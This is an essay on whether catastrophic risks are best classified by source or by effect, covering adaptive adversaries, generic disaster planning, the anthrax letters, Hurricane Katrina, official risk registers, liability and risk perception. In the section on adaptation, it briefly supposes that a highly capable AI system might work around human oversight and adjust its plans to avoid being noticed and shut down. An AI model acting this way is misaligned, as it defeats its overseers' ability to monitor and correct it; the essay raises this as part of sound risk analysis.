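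Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, but they argue that the record still helps assess risks that have grown. If natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by 870 using the lowest limit. Anyone who claims this should be able to explain the increase. If modern conditions have more than doubled a risk, most of it now comes from human circumstances.

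This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it gives little support to the source label, because a planner can't tell from the label how much modern conditions have added.

Planners also don't need a source label such as "natural" when they can estimate a risk's probability directly. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide. *Extinction of the human species* gives Ord's estimate that an asteroid that size has a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting Earth in the coming century.

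The probability argument is strongest for dangers that nobody has thought of. Humanity's survival so far is evidence that an unknown natural process is unlikely to suddenly kill everyone, but it is not evidence that technologies yet to be invented are safe. This is a good reason to separate natural from human-made risks when estimating the chance of extinction from unknown causes, but a much weaker one when deciding how to prepare for a volcano.

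### Adversaries who adapt

An attacker can look at a defence and go around it:

1. An agent that wants to cause harm can choose its method in response to defences, while an asteroid can't.
2. Methods that work against a danger that doesn't respond can fail badly against one that does.
3. A classification should separate risks that need different methods of analysis and defence.
4. So it should separate deliberate harm from accidents and natural events.

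A hypothetical case shows why the second premise matters. Without protection, a disaster would kill 1,000 people in one city or 800 in another. The government can afford to protect only one city completely, and it chooses the first.

If the danger is an earthquake that is equally likely to strike either city, protecting the first city reduces expected deaths from 900 to 400, saving 500 lives on average. If the danger is a group of terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible, they will attack the second city instead of the first, so deaths fall only from 1,000 to 800 and the same protection saves 200 lives.

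In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended using standard risk assessment for terrorism. Analysts estimate the probability of an attack, the probability that it would succeed and the damage it would do, and multiply the three. Ezell and colleagues argued that the probabilities of terrorist attacks and earthquakes are not fundamentally different, because every probability depends on what the analyst knows.

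Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an attacker may act on the analysts' results. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers learn of the ranking. They avoid the top two, which they expect the government to have prepared for, and the bottom two, which they expect to fail. They choose the third, so the ranking is wrong because they learned of it, however skilled the experts were.

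Keeping the ranking secret would not solve the problem, because attackers may know things that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack, A and B:

| Attackers | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

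The defender can't tell elite attackers from ordinary ones, so sees only the bottom row. There, type A seems about four times as likely to succeed as type B, but only because elite attackers usually chose it. The defender spends the budget on stopping type A, and the attackers switch to type B, with which both groups succeed about twice as often as with type A.

If all the attacks had been type B, with the same success rates, about 1,030 would have succeeded instead of 615. The example is a little artificial, since it doesn't explain why elite attackers mostly chose the harder attack, and 11 attempts are too few to establish a 91 per cent success rate. But it shows that even a large and accurate set of records can lead defenders to choose the wrong defence when attackers can change their plans.

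Brown and Cox recommend preparing for several things the attacker might know. In another of their examples, attackers can target one of two ports. An attack on port A has a 30 per cent chance of success, and an attack on port B has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on either port would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both.

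The best way to defend two ports depends on what the attackers can find out in advance. A simple analysis predicts an attack on port B, which would justify spending the whole budget there. But suppose the attackers can find out beforehand whether an attack on port B would work, and there is a 40 per cent chance that they learn it would fail and turn to port A. Defending only port B would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both ports would save 576,000. If the attackers could learn little in advance, defending only port B would be the better choice.

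Supporters of the standard method can answer that a careful analyst would ask what the terrorists know and adjust the probabilities. Brown and Cox agree that analysts can model an attacker's decisions, but want them to do so explicitly rather than compress everything into one estimated probability of attack. In their later reply to Ezell and colleagues, they add that asking analysts to consider the attackers' knowledge may be worse than useless if the attackers know things the analysts don't. That seems right when the missing knowledge is important, though sometimes an analyst will know enough to make a useful estimate.

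This exchange does not refute the second premise, since both sides now agree that an analyst has to think about how terrorists will respond, which is unnecessary for an earthquake.

### Source or the ability to adapt?

The conclusion is less secure, because the argument is about adaptation and things other than people might adapt. *Extinction of the human species* describes how a highly capable AI system that didn't fully share human goals might try to get around human oversight. It could then cause extinction through indifference. If its developers blocked one route, it might look for another, as terrorists would. The same method of analysis therefore suits both, although the AI system is a different source and has no wish to cause harm.

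Many human-made risks resemble natural hazards because they don't involve an adversary. A laboratory worker who accidentally drops a flask hasn't planned a way around the ventilation system. Engineers can estimate the probability of such accidents from past failures, much as they would for a natural hazard. A classification that only separated natural from human-made risks would group these accidents with terrorism, so the argument about adversaries doesn't support it.

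Classifying sources by intent isn't quite right either, because a source can weaken a defence without intending harm. If a country restricts carbon emissions, a company might move its factory to a country that doesn't. The company doesn't want to damage the climate, but its response makes the restriction less effective. A regulator who assumed that emissions would stay where they were would make the same kind of mistake as the defender of port B.

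Adaptation also comes in degrees. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but it can't read about the vaccine beforehand and prepare. Brown and Cox's examples depend on an attacker who can gather information and choose between plans. That ability is a better basis for the distinction than whether the danger is human, and it is partly a matter of capability.

Brown and Cox's practical advice depends even less on the source of a risk. They recommend spending less effort on guessing where terrorists will strike and more on finding the investments that would best keep infrastructure working after a severe disruption. They point out that this resilience also helps after accidents and natural disasters. A power company that followed the advice might install spare transformers without deciding whether a storm or a bomb was more likely to destroy the old ones.

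A defender who knows that a danger can adapt may also need to know who or what is adapting, and what it wants, to choose a response. Brown and Cox note that deterrence matters against terrorists but has no place in the safety analysis of a machine that might fail. A government can discourage some attackers by showing them that an attack would probably fail, and others by threatening to punish them. Both methods may fail against a group that expects the world to end next week. The threat of prison might not deter an AI system, but the system might change its plans if it expected its operators to notice and shut it down.

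## Arguments for putting effects first

Many disaster researchers think governments should do most of their emergency planning by preparing for the consequences that many hazards share, with short additions for anything peculiar to one hazard. They call this all-hazards or generic planning. By storing spare transformers, for example, a power company can prepare for the loss of equipment without predicting the cause. If this is the best way to plan, governments should classify risks first by effect, such as mass casualties or failed harvests, and then by source.

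### The work that every disaster creates

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, founding director of the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, argued for generic disaster planning for many years. In *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991), he questioned the habit of thinking about disasters as hurricanes, earthquakes or chemical explosions, and the division between "Acts of God" and disasters that people create. He preferred to treat a disaster as a social event, so that planners would focus less on the physics of a flood than on what people and organisations have to do when it comes.

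Quarantelli's argument in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (1994) depends on a distinction between agent-generated and response-generated demands. The agent is the flood, chemical or other thing that does the damage. Agent-generated demands come directly from it, such as the need for sandbags in a flood or medical examinations after a radiation leak. Response-generated demands come from the effort to help. When rescuers arrive from many organisations, somebody has to share out the tasks, pass on information and settle who decides what. Researchers who studied a massive fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990 identified 346 organisations on site. A flood that drew as many would give local officials much the same coordination problems, even though it would require sandbags instead of hoses.

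Different hazards also create overlapping needs. Quarantelli endorses a list of six functions that nearly every disaster requires: warnings, evacuation, shelter, emergency medical care, search and rescue, and protection of property. The amount of each varies enormously. One earthquake may leave tens of thousands of people homeless and another only a handful, but both create some need for shelter.

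He concludes that one organisation should coordinate planning for all kinds of disaster, with special provisions for tasks such as decontaminating an area after a radiation leak. This should cost less than writing separate plans. He also thinks it has a political advantage, because people worried about floods and people worried about chemical plants can campaign for the same budget.

The evidence comes from more than 535 field studies of natural and technological disasters that the centre had conducted by 1993, and from similar work by researchers in three dozen countries. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, reports that survivors hardly ever panicked. They usually started searching for victims before the full impact was over, and typically made more than 90 per cent of the rescues. Crime rates almost always dropped. Most problems arose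 in the organisations trying to help.

Quarantelli saw no significant difference between how people behaved in natural and technological disasters. The same kinds of warning persuaded people to leave whether the danger was a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. His 1994 paper adds that hospitals tended to treat the less seriously injured first, and that communities often failed to use all their medical facilities properly.

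This is good evidence that a town doesn't need separate evacuation plans for floods and factory explosions. But field studies are not controlled comparisons, and even many of them together can share the same gaps. These findings mainly concern the emergency period of sudden disasters in a single community, so they provide little evidence about what happens years later or about a danger that affects the whole world.

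Quarantelli thought planners should distinguish disasters by properties such as speed of onset, length of warning, duration, scope and destructive potential. Most earthquakes and explosions leave no time to evacuate, so they belong together in evacuation planning despite their different sources. Chemicals can explode, burn, suffocate or pollute, so a planner learns very little from the label "chemical disaster". Most of the properties he named are effects in a broad sense, but his list also includes predictability and controllability, which depend partly on the source.

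His case is also weaker for prevention than for response. *Similarities and Differences in Institutional Responses to Natural and Technological Disasters*, a paper from the same centre, concludes that the generic approach works best during the emergency, less well for recovery, and least well for mitigation (preventing or reducing the harm in advance). This largely agrees with the argument from prevention.

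### One food plan for three catastrophes

Catastrophes with different sources can also cause harm in the same way. Asteroid impacts, very large eruptions and nuclear wars overlap on Avin and colleagues' grid because all three could block sunlight and cut food production. *What could go wrong?*, a blogger's review of catastrophe lists, takes their work as a sign that the food system is especially vulnerable to many global catastrophes.

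The same food plan could therefore work whichever of the three darkened the sky. Governments could keep reserves, agree to feed people with grain that normally goes to livestock, and store seed for crops that tolerate cold. Companies could learn to make food that needs no sunlight, for instance by growing edible bacteria on natural gas.

A plan that is not worth its cost against any single risk can be worth it against several. To use invented figures, suppose each of the three events (an asteroid impact, an eruption and a nuclear war) has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century, and that the plan costs 3 billion dollars and would prevent 200 billion dollars of losses after any one of them. Its expected benefit is 2 billion dollars against any one event, which is less than it costs, but about 6 billion dollars against all three. If each source has its own office, all three offices will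 reasonably reject the plan, while an office responsible for food would accept it.

The calculation assumes that the plan would work equally well in every case, which is doubtful. Volcanic particles mostly fall out of the atmosphere within a few years, but soot from burning cities could last longer because sunlight heats it and lifts it higher. A reserve large enough for an eruption might run out before the end of a nuclear winter. Astronomers might also see a large asteroid years in advance, leaving time to stockpile, whereas a war could begin within hours.

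Trade is probably a bigger difference between a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war. According to *What could go wrong?*, Ó hÉigeartaigh's review of extinction risks suggests that places such as Australia would stay fairly habitable after a supervolcano cooled the Earth, so a government might count on buying Australian grain. After a nuclear war, that government might have no working ports, and Australia might refuse to send its ships.

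A planner can deal with this by separating lost sunlight with trade still running from lost sunlight with trade broken. This still sorts by effect, and it covers cases that sorting by source would miss, such as an eruption so severe that frightened governments ban food exports. But the planner has to go back to the sources to estimate how likely each situation is. The shared pathway is therefore a strong reason to have one food plan, but less of a reason to ignore what might cause the loss of sunlight.

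### Treating the victims before finding the cause

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. When doctors diagnosed the first victim, a photo editor in Florida, nobody knew about the letters. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, mentioned that the man had drunk from a stream, which suggested a natural infection, but the patient needed antibiotics whether the infection was natural or deliberate.

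A response to the 2001 anthrax letters would have been useless if it had waited for the source to be identified, because investigators took years to identify a suspect. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent the letters, but he died in 2008 before any trial, and the bureau closed the case in 2010. A scientific panel said in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

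The same attack also shows that responders can't ignore the source entirely. Two postal workers at a Washington sorting centre died after officials assumed that spores would not escape from sealed envelopes. To protect them, officials needed to understand how the spores spread, and the sender's name would not have helped. But once officials realised that someone was sending spores by post, they knew to look for victims in sorting centres and mail rooms, which they would have had no reason to do after a natural infection from a stream.

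COVID-19 is a stronger example because its source is still in dispute. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, the first human vaccine trial began in March, and mass vaccination began in December. None of this required knowing whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. A register that sorted pandemics first by source would have no agreed place for the worst one in a century, even though everyone agrees that it was a pandemic.

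Uncertainty about how this pandemic started matters more for preventing the next one, since inspecting markets won't stop a laboratory leak. But governments don't have to wait for an answer. Either route could start another pandemic, whichever one started this pandemic, so their plans need to include both categories.

The argument from unknown causes works when the same action helps whatever the source turns out to be, but not when the right action against one source would be catastrophic against another. After an explosion, firefighters can start work immediately, but military officers must find out what exploded before anyone retaliates, because retaliating after mistaking a small asteroid for a missile would itself be a disaster.

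### Disasters that never quite end

Researchers who followed technological disasters over longer periods found differences that the emergency studies could easily miss. Kim (金, 1995), in *Disaster Planning*, reviews both sides of this debate. One of the main examples is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which by Kim's account killed and injured nobody but led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition to nuclear power and higher construction costs in the industry. A classification by death toll would not count it as a disaster.

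The psychologist Andrew Baum (not Seth Baum, who wrote about natural risks) named four features that set technological disasters apart. First, they may involve toxic substances. Second, they may have no clear low point, after which everyone can see that the worst is over. Flood victims can watch the water go down, but people near a leaking reactor may wonder for decades whether they will get cancer. Third, people expect to control technology, so a failure feels like a loss of control. Fourth, there is somebody to blame.

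Stephen Couch and Steve Kroll-Smith made a similar argument about slow disasters such as the contamination at Love Canal in New York State and the underground fire at Centralia, Pennsylvania. Residents tend to pull together after a sudden natural disaster, but when the danger grows gradually, they may disagree about how serious it is and what to do. Experts can add to the conflict by interpreting the same uncertain data differently. Couch and Kroll-Smith also associated these disasters with severe distress and much grassroots activism.

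These findings seem to contradict Quarantelli, who says that community disasters very rarely produce new cases of severe mental illness. But he does allow for sleeplessness, anxiety and irritability, which he says usually pass without treatment. He was also writing mainly about sudden disasters. A neighbourhood that slowly discovers poison under its houses is a different case, so both descriptions could be right.

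It is less clear that the source explains the difference. Two of Andrew Baum's four features, toxicity and the lack of a low point, describe what the danger does. A nightclub fire is a technological disaster, but it usually has an obvious end. Natural arsenic in a village's wells might leave families worrying for years, much like an industrial leak. A hurricane and Love Canal differ in duration and damage as well as source, so comparing them can't show which of these explains the difference. Researchers would need to compare disasters that have different sources but last equally long and do similar damage.

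The flood from the dam collapse at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, was sudden, so it had a clear low point. According to Kim, researchers still found anxiety, depression, hostility and disturbed sleep among survivors several years later. A human-made disaster can therefore leave lasting distress even when it has a clear low point, but the study doesn't show whether the same people would have been as distressed after an equally deadly natural flood.

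Blame is harder to treat as an effect because it depends partly on the source. People can't blame anyone for a storm, though they can blame officials who failed to prepare for it, and Couch and Kroll-Smith expected less conflict when nobody had caused the danger. A recovery plan should therefore record the source. *A typology for the classification of disasters*, a scheme for mental health workers, includes "acts of God as opposed to man made" as one of five criteria, alongside duration, personal impact, potential for occurrence and control over future impact. Including the source as one criterion among several seems reasonable. After reviewing the evidence on both sides, Kim recommends generic planning for natural and human-made disasters together.

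### What an attack adds

A general plan can cover deliberate attacks in an extra chapter, because most of the work that an attack creates and an accident does not is added to the ordinary work without changing it. A patient with burns needs the same treatment after a bombing as after a gas explosion. After a bombing, police also have to preserve evidence at the scene while paramedics move the injured through it. Officials have to consider whether the attackers will strike again and may need to keep some of their own plans secret, and hospitals may need guards.

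Sometimes, though, the source of an emergency makes the standard procedure dangerous rather than just adding a task. After a chemical leak, it is sensible to gather everyone from a building at one well-known assembly point. But if an attacker knows where the assembly point is, a second bomb could kill them there.

Quarantelli's evidence doesn't cover this case, because the field studies concerned natural and technological disasters. He and other researchers put wars, riots and terrorist attacks in a separate class of "conflict" crises. Kim explains that nearly everybody wants a disaster to end as soon as possible, while in a conflict at least one side is trying to do damage. After a disaster, the number of patients arriving at hospitals rises quickly, peaks and falls, and the less seriously injured tend to come first. During a riot, by contrast, patients arrive irregularly and in no particular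 order of severity.

According to *Disaster Research*, an encyclopedia article, the field gained continuity in the 1950s because the American military supported research on peacetime disasters to learn how civilians might react to nuclear and biological warfare. The research was useful for that purpose only if people behaved similarly after an attack and after a tornado. They may well do so in the first few hours, when they mostly want to find their families, but hundreds of studies of floods and explosions can't confirm it.

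So the finding that source makes little difference means only that people behave in much the same way during natural and technological emergencies. It doesn't justify dropping the distinction between accidents and attacks.

### Catastrophes that differ in kind from disasters

Quarantelli placed another limit on his own findings. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) written soon after Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast in August 2005, he argued that a catastrophe is more than a large disaster. He gave six differences:

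- The event damages most or all of a community's buildings, including the bases of its emergency services.
- Local officials can't do their usual jobs, sometimes well into the recovery.
- Nearby communities can't help, because the event has hit them too.
- Nearly all everyday activities stop at once.
- National news organisations shape the public picture more than usual, and rumours spread further.
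- The national government and its leaders become directly involved.

Disasters can differ greatly in how much housing they destroy. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of homes on the Caribbean island of St Croix, so people could not move in with relatives nearby, and a plan that relied on this for shelter would have failed. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 was a major disaster, but at worst the city lost less than 2 per cent of its housing, and people who had lost their homes stayed with friends and family.

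The field studies that support generic planning are weaker evidence for global catastrophes, because every one of them was done when there was an unharmed region outside the disaster. After a nuclear winter there might be no such region. Quarantelli found that individuals still behaved well in catastrophes, with neighbours helping each other and little panic, but that organisations performed worse as the damage grew. Nobody has observed how people or organisations would behave if the whole world were short of food. Confidence in response plans for global catastrophes therefore has to come from modelling and exercises, and should be lower than confidence in plans for floods.

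None of this favours sorting by source, however, because Quarantelli draws his line by how much of a community stops working, which is an effect. His examples of catastrophes include typhoons in the Philippines and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, both of which left neighbouring areas unable to help. His argument shows that planners should separate small effects from enormous ones before assuming that the same plan will work for both.

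### Terrorism and the response to Katrina

The United States has tested what happens when a government reorganises itself around one source of risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed the previously independent Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 2003. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the department used for planning in 2005 were terrorist attacks. That August, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people across the region. Many residents waited days for food, water and rescue.

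Critics blamed the focus on terrorism for the slow response. Quarantelli argues more specifically that FEMA still had considerable expertise in its lower ranks but was structurally weak because of its subordinate position in the new department. Some disaster researchers had been predicting trouble for at least three years, so the criticism was not only hindsight.

Several facts count against blaming the focus on terrorism for the poor response to Katrina. One of the 15 scenarios was a major hurricane, and in 2004 officials had rehearsed for a storm that flooded New Orleans. FEMA was already part of the new department when four hurricanes hit Florida that year, and its response drew far less criticism. The agency had also reacted slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, long before the turn to counterterrorism. And Katrina would have overwhelmed a better agency. Water covered 80 per cent of New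 Orleans after levees and floodwalls failed, and flooding forced many emergency organisations out of their buildings. Quarantelli reports, on evidence he admits is anecdotal, that only about two-thirds of police officers reported for duty and stayed.

The department had also adopted an all-hazards plan less than a year earlier. The National Response Plan was meant to cover attacks, accidents and natural disasters. It put effects first, but much of the country's organisation and spending prioritised terrorism. An official classification evidently has little effect if staff and money are allocated according to a different one.

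The reorganisation probably made the response worse, but it is hard to say by how much. There is stronger evidence that demoting FEMA did harm than that planning for terrorism did. A department devoted to floods could also have given its emergency agency too little authority. Preparing for attacks can help after a storm, because both require working radios and spare hospital beds. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA in the department but strengthened its position and restored preparedness responsibilities it had lost.

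Hurricane Katrina is also hard to classify by source, because the storm was natural but engineers had designed the floodwalls that failed. Residents stranded on their roofs needed boats regardless of which cause was considered the main one.

### How official classifications combine the two

Governments and international bodies rarely choose one basis and keep to it. Five well-known schemes show how they mix them:

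| Scheme | What qualifies a risk | How officials or researchers then group it |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | Serious national impact, judged with likelihood | By themes such as terrorism and human health, with separate planning for common consequences |
| UN hazard profiles, 2025 revision | Potential to cause harm | 281 hazards in eight types, mostly by kind of process |
| UN note on hazards with escalation potential, 2023 | Potential to become a global catastrophe | Ten hazards in four types |
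| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, and RAND's 2024 assessment | Severe harm to infrastructure or civilisation | By named hazard, such as supervolcanoes or nuclear war |
| Definition of global catastrophic biological risks, 2017 | Sudden disaster beyond collective control | One class for natural, accidental and deliberate events |

Every scheme selects risks by their effects, and most then sort them by something closer to source. This order is sensible because officials need a measure of harm to decide which risks to list, and they need to know what kind of hazard each one is to find an expert on it.

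The British government goes furthest in building a separate system for effects. Its officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, then identify consequences that recur across these scenarios, such as mass casualties or a loss of electricity. Local planners can prepare for those consequences without writing a plan for every risk. To use invented figures, if the worst pandemic would need 50,000 extra hospital beds and the worst attack would need 2,000, a country ready for the pandemic would have enough beds for either. But some might be the wrong kind, since the attack might fill a few specialist burns units while ordinary wards stand empty.

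The UN's 2023 note is less consistent. *What could go wrong?* lists its ten hazards, which include volcanic aerosols, deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons, disruption of infrastructure and international armed conflict. The researchers chose the hazards because they could escalate, but grouped them by source, as geological, biological, technological and social. One of the ten, armed conflict, falls outside UNDRR's own definition of a hazard. Among the traits that the ten share, exponential growth and the ability to get around established responses are effects, while "technological origins" is a source.

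According to *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, the examples Congress listed in the 2022 Act include pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani could not find clear criteria for choosing these examples. The RAND researchers followed a similar list. They treated severe pandemics as one hazard, whether the disease came from nature or synthetic biology, but listed AI separately. An AI system that helped someone release a virus would therefore belong under both pandemics and AI.

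The 2017 biological definition avoids that overlap by putting every source in one class. It suits people who develop vaccines or build hospitals, but a government that wanted to prevent a biological disaster would have to divide the class again by source.

Lists of hazards are also incomplete. *What could go wrong?* compares the national risk assessments of five democracies and finds that all five cover climate change and pandemics, but coverage of other global risks varies widely. Britain's assessment covered most of them but omitted asteroids. A country that classifies risks only by hazard has no plan for a hazard missing from its list. If it also has a plan for lost sunlight, perhaps written with volcanoes in mind, it can still feed people after an asteroid impact.

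## Blame, law and public concern

A food plan can feed survivors whether an asteroid or people darkened the sky. If people did, the survivors may also want to know who was responsible and how to stop them from doing it again. Because no one is to blame for an asteroid impact, responsibility is a different reason to classify human-caused catastrophes separately, even if a natural catastrophe did exactly the same damage.

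### Blame as a means of prevention

The argument from culpability has three premises:

1. People who expect blame for causing a catastrophe take more care not to cause one.
2. Blame can have this effect only if somebody asks whether people caused the harm, and what those people knew and wanted.
3. A classification by effect hides the answers to these questions.
4. So a classification by effect gives up a means of prevention, and source should have its own class.

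Cotton-Barratt and colleagues support the first premise. They call the possibility of being found culpable an important incentive and expect prevention to work better if creating or hiding a catastrophic risk becomes more blameworthy. This is plausible, since a laboratory director who could go to prison after a leak has good reason to repair the air filters.

But the incentive is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. Suppose a laboratory worth 100 million dollars causes an outbreak that costs the world a trillion dollars. A court could take everything the laboratory owns and still recover only one ten-thousandth of the damage, so its owners have no more to lose from a trillion-dollar outbreak than from one that costs 100 million. If the outbreak killed everyone, no court would be left to impose a penalty. Governments can partly solve this by punishing carelessness before it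 does any harm, for instance by fining a laboratory for a broken filter.

Blame also deters only some of the people who create risks. It suits what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call accident risks, because a few identifiable people know about the danger and would rather avoid it. Terrorists who expect to die have little reason to fear a trial. People who create an unseen risk don't know they are doing anything dangerous, although a court could blame them for failing to check. Millions of people share the blame for climate change, so each person's share is too small to change much. The argument from blame is therefore a better reason to separate accidents from other risks than to separate human causes from natural ones.

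The third premise is the weakest, because an official can file a laboratory leak under "pandemic" while the police investigate the laboratory. Classifying by source can also hide responsibility. Aronsson-Storrier, in *Beyond early warning systems*, writes that there is "no such thing as a 'natural' disaster", because disasters are largely products of society. If a mayor lets a developer build on a flood plain and a flood later kills the residents, calling the disaster "natural" protects the mayor from blame, although it doesn't settle who was at fault.

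### Why people hide accidents

Blame can also make a catastrophe more likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report that it often motivates people to hide risks, which can create new dangers or worsen existing ones. They cite case studies by Chernov and Sornette and conclude that accountability must be effectively enforceable.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. A doctor who believed the official story would have looked for patients who had eaten the meat rather than people living downwind of the laboratory. The officials had much more to gain from lying about the source than about the symptoms. Effects are usually harder to disguise, although the KGB confiscated hospital records.

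An example with invented figures shows how a penalty could backfire. Suppose a leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic if the laboratory reports it at once, and a 1 in 100 chance if the laboratory hides it. A heavy penalty for leaks makes laboratories more careful, but also more secretive:

| Policy | Leaks per decade | Reported | Hidden | Expected pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.019 |
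| Heavy penalty | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.033 |

The penalty prevents four leaks but raises the expected number of pandemics by about three-quarters. With six leaks, it would reduce the danger only if laboratories hid fewer than about one in four of them.

A government could do better by punishing concealment much more severely than leaks and being lenient with laboratories that report promptly. American pilots, for example, can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they quickly report it to NASA's confidential reporting system. Leniency works best if people expect investigators to find out anyway. So the objection applies more to badly designed penalties than to blame in general.

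### A disaster treaty that leaves blame out

Lawyers can deal with help for victims separately from blame, as the International Law Commission did in its *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016). The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wanted to help countries reduce the risk of disasters and respond to them, so that people's essential needs are met and their rights respected.

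The draft articles define a disaster mainly by its effects. A calamitous event must cause many deaths, great suffering, mass displacement, or large-scale damage to property or the environment, and thereby seriously disrupt society. A huge earthquake under empty ocean would not qualify. An event that could have caused serious disruption might still qualify if good emergency planning prevented the worst, so a government doesn't lose the protection of the articles by preparing well.

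Some similar agreements cover only natural disasters, but the International Law Commission decided not to limit its articles by a disaster's origin. In its commentary, the Commission calls a distinction between natural and human-made disasters "artificial and difficult to sustain in practice", because causes interact in complex ways. The articles also cover slow disasters, such as droughts and rising seas, and series of small floods or landslides that are calamitous only when taken together.

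The main exception is war. An armed conflict does not in itself count as a disaster, though an earthquake in a war zone can. The articles don't apply where international humanitarian law, which regulates conduct in war, already governs the response. The International Law Commission explains that people in armed conflicts may need different protection and have different rights under other rules. Source matters here because it determines which body of law applies.

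The draft articles leave questions of fault to other rules. The Commission avoided describing relief workers as "acting on behalf of" a state, so as not to prejudge whether that state was responsible for their conduct. It had dealt with state responsibility in separate articles in 2001. In principle, a country poisoned by a neighbour's factory could receive aid under one set of rules and claim compensation under another.

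The 2016 articles are not yet a treaty. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly decided in December 2025 to hold a conference to negotiate a binding agreement. More than 25 governments and regional groups had sent in proposals, according to *Towards a Legally Binding Convention on the Protection of Persons* (2026), a guide from the women's environmental organisation WEDO. A working group met in April 2026 to combine these with the Commission's draft. *Syria joins UN talks on landmark disaster protection convention* (Alzuhairi, 2026) reports that a preparatory committee then met in New York from 31 August to 4 September, and that Syria took part in the talks for the first time.

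Governments plan to negotiate from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if they need them. The conference was due to meet in Manila, but the United Nations has dropped that plan and is considering another location. Delegates could still change the definition of a disaster.

### Who pays for the damage

Compensation law often has to consider the source. Under the 1992 international convention on oil pollution from tankers, a ship's owner normally pays for a spill even if nobody was careless. The owner pays nothing if they can prove that the spill resulted from war or from an exceptional and unavoidable natural event, or that an outsider deliberately caused all the damage. The convention also caps what the owner has to pay, unless the owner caused the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that damage was likely. Spills that do the same damage can therefore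 cost the owner nothing, a limited sum or the full amount, depending on how they happened.

A fishing crew loses the same income from an oil spill whether a storm, a saboteur or an act of war caused it. If a storm or sabotage exempts the ship's owner from liability, an international fund can compensate the crew up to its own limit. Companies that receive oil by sea finance the fund, which doesn't pay after an act of war. Apart from the war exclusion and the limit, the source of a spill determines who pays, while the damage determines how much the victims can claim. This seems a sensible way to use both source and effects.

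A legal finding about the source of a disaster isn't always a safe basis for a scientific classification, because it can depend on more than the facts about the source. Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear reactor pay for an accident regardless of fault, unless an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused it. The tsunami at Fukushima followed one of the strongest earthquakes ever recorded, but the government judged that the exception did not apply, and the operator, TEPCO, has paid compensation with state support. The government's judgment fits the earlier conclusion that people were the source of the radioactive release and the tsunami was its trigger. But officials also had to consider who could afford to pay and what the public would accept.

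### How people judge equal harms

Law and deterrence aside, people may find human-caused harm worse. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments in which participants judged the same bad outcome more negatively when people had caused it than when nature had. In a presentation, Siegrist (2018) gave the wording of two scenarios in which oil leaked into the sea and more than 1,200 birds died. The leak occurred on an oil platform in one scenario and came from natural cracks in the seabed in the other.

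The same number of birds died in both spills, but participants might not have imagined equal harms. They could have assumed that the platform would leak again, or that wildlife near a natural seep had adapted to the oil. Their ratings also depend on what they thought they were judging. Someone rating the whole event may reasonably judge a spill to be worse if a company's carelessness caused it, while someone rating only the loss of the birds should give both spills the same score.

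Siegrist and Sütterlin explain their results by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something by the feelings it produces. Participants' reported feelings fully accounted for the difference in their ratings. They regard this reliance on feelings as a source of biased decisions, but the statistics don't prove that it is a bias. Anger at a careless company, for example, could be an appropriate response to what the company did.

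They also gave participants identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, and participants judged nuclear power more negatively. This shows that attitudes to a technology can affect how people interpret new information about it. It does not show that people prefer natural hazards, because both power sources are human technologies.

An older survey compared hazards that were not equally harmful. In *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic (1999) asked 68 people to rate five natural hazards and 28 technological ones on 30 characteristics, and to give each a general rating for ecological risk. On average, the two groups received similar general ratings. Respondents thought the natural hazards did less harm to ecosystems, species and people, but were far less avoidable.

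This doesn't contradict the oil-spill experiments, because a flood and a pesticide can differ in almost every way. The survey does suggest why the spills might have seemed different. If people think natural harm is hard to avoid, they will see an oil leak from a platform as a failure and a leak from the seabed as bad luck.

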